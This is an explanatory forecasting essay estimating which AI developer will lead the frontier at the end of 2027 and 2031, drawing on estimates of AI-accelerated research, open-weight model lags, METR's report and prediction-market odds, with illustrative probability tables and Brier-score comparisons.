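Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why this implies a much larger change for researchers. A model's capability depends on both training compute and the quality of the methods. If progress doubles while compute grows at its old rate, methods must be improving more than twice as fast. When the two inputs contribute equally, the required speed-up *x* in methods satisfies

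0.5 + 0.5*x* = 2

so *x* is 3. Researchers also need compute to run experiments. If researchers' work and experiments matter equally, speeding up methods by a factor of two to three takes four to nine times as much work from the researchers. Cotra's rough estimate for the present is ten times, because the easiest ideas go first. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve times.

Such a speed-up could lead to further speed-ups. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They mean a system so good that a company would rather give up all its human researchers than give up the system. Their earlier models had given a speed-up of 1.7 times by November 2026 less than a 4% chance. They see a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. A developer that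 got there a few months before the others might gain a lead equal to years of ordinary progress.

But faster research makes a lead last only if rivals don't speed up as well. The table shows where a follower that starts four months behind would be after a year, with both firms' progress measured in months at the old pace.

| Leader's pace | Follower's pace | Gap after a year, in months of old-pace progress | Time the follower is behind |
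|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 4 | 4 months |
| 1.9 | 1.9 | 4 | 2.1 months |
| 1.9 | 1.4 | 10 | 5.3 months |
| 1.9 | 1.0 | 14.8 | 7.8 months |

If all developers speed up equally, followers take less time to match the leader's earlier results even though the gap in capability hasn't changed. Shorter delays alone therefore don't show that the leader is losing its advantage.

METR's figures are consistent with each of these cases. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its acceleration look larger than it was, or competitors may tune their models more closely to the tests.

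Public scores show little sign of anyone pulling away. Epoch AI found that the best public score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024. That line reaches 167 in late October 2026, and the two models then in first place were only slightly above 166. The acceleration becomes clear only with unreleased models included, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI improving its own successors.)

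### How long followers take

Raschka measured the delay for each open-weight model as the time from the day a public proprietary model first matched its score to the day its weights came out.

| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot), November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon), December 2026 | 175 |

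These delays don't show a steady trend. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day delay is close to the 2.1 months in the case where both firms speed up equally, but one model is weak evidence. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because the delay grows daily until the next release.

Other measures give longer delays. Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of six to seven months for cybersecurity skills. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14.

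A developer a few months behind may still be close enough to hurt the leader. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. If customers accept a cheaper model that is three months behind, the leader has less money to spend on its next one. This is still only a risk, because the leaders' revenue has held up so far.

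Matching the frontier of a few months ago is also much easier than passing the current one. By Epoch AI's measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. State of AI had forecast that a Chinese developer would take first place on a major leaderboard, and estimated the remaining gap at about one release cycle.

The three main developers overtake one another after short delays. Nine leads on Epoch AI's index had ended by August 2026, and the median lead lasted 84 days. This is the strongest evidence that rivals will keep catching up, but all of it predates any AI system able to run a research program by itself.

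### Hidden models, rules and chips

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential material from the report, cut most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers." Anthropic therefore seems to believe that its rivals could use what it knows. Departing employees or thieves can take such secrets. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself, which would shorten a lead when it mattered most.

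Unreleased models also make public rankings a less reliable guide to who is actually ahead. A developer that gets more value from using its best model for research than from selling it may delay the release, and could fall to third on a public index while increasing its real lead. The example counts public models because outsiders can check them, so it will miss such a lead.

Government rules on releases could have a similar effect. Delaying a single American model by one month could decide who is first on December 31, because a month is more than a third of a typical lead. American controls on chip exports hold back the Chinese developers in the group of others, so that group's 2031 chance rises if the controls loosen and falls if they tighten. Mergers matter less if the question's rules give credit to whoever directs the research, although a buyer can break up a good team.

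### The worked example

The example mixes two cases. Either the lead keeps changing hands, as it has since 2024, or one developer pulls ahead and stays there. The second case requires AI to keep speeding up research (say 80%), the leader to gain more from this than its closest rivals (40%), and the leader to sell the resulting models (80%). Multiplying these gives about 25%.

If a developer pulls away by the end of 2027, the example gives a 65% chance that it is Anthropic, because Anthropic leads now and has the best-documented acceleration. OpenAI may have made similar gains that no outsider has measured. The table gives the chances for December 31, 2027. For groups, the last column shows the average number of top-three places, because a group can have more than one.

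| Candidate | First, if the lead keeps changing hands | First, if one developer pulls away | First, combined | In the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 31% | 65% | 40% | 90% |
| OpenAI | 31% | 20% | 28% | 90% |
| Google | 23% | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Other established developers | 12% | 5% | 10% | 0.45 places |
| Newcomers | 3% | Near 0 | 2% | 0.05 places |

The forecast depends most on the weight given to the second case. With no weight on that case, Anthropic's chance of first place is 31%, the same as OpenAI's. At a weight of 50%, Anthropic's chance would be 48%.

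For December 31, 2031, the example keeps the 25% weight but allows more time for other firms to arrive.

| Candidate | First, if the lead keeps changing hands | First, if one developer pulls away | First, combined | In the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 21% | 45% | 27% | 60% |
| OpenAI | 21% | 27% | 23% | 60% |
| Google | 24% | 13% | 21% | 65% |
| Other established developers | 19% | 12% | 17% | 0.85 places |
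| Newcomers | 15% | 3% | 12% | 0.3 places |

These numbers are an illustration, and their expected Brier scores are only slightly better than that of an even guess among the five rows. If the 2027 probabilities are exactly right, they will score 0.142 on average, against 0.160 for the even guess. Certainty that Anthropic will lead would score worse, at 0.24. The 2031 forecast would score 0.157, barely better than the even guess. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, AI companies may have changed so much by 2031 that the question no longer makes sense.

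The top-three forecasts should be more useful. According to them, OpenAI and Anthropic will very probably still be frontier developers in a year, Google probably will be, and by 2031 another developer will more likely than not hold one of the three places.

### Who will build human-level AI first

Metaculus and Manifold both have public forecasts on a related question. On Metaculus, where people forecast for accuracy scores, 61 forecasters had predicted who will develop the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) as of November 2025, and they gave Google the best chance. That question appeared alongside Barnett's *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* (2020). The Manifold prices are also from November 2025.

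| Candidate | Metaculus | Manifold | Worked example, first at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 34.6% | 24% | 20% |
| OpenAI | 21.2% | 29% | 28% |
| Anthropic | 18.2% | 12% | 40% |
| Everyone else | 26% | About 35% | 12% |

The example gives Anthropic more than twice the chance that either site does, probably mostly because the sites' forecasts are older. Google was taking the lead the month they were made, and Anthropic's long run in first place on Arena came later. But if the lead fades within months, a change in first place shouldn't much affect a forecast about a distant event. The example would give Anthropic and OpenAI equal chances if it left out the case in which one developer pulls away, so anyone who rejects that case should be closer to the older forecasts.

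The questions also differ in that the first developer to build human-level AI needs to be ahead on one unknown day, possibly with an unreleased model, whereas the Manifold question counts only what a developer has shown in public. The Manifold question closes at the end of 2029, and if nobody has succeeded by then, whoever has made the most progress wins.

Manifold's traders put 9% on a government or a group of governments, which the worked example leaves out. A government is unlikely to appear on a commercial index, but it could take over a developer's work if it saw AI research as a matter of national security. Under the question's rules, a laboratory led by a government would count as a win for the government, while a private company working with government money would be credited itself.
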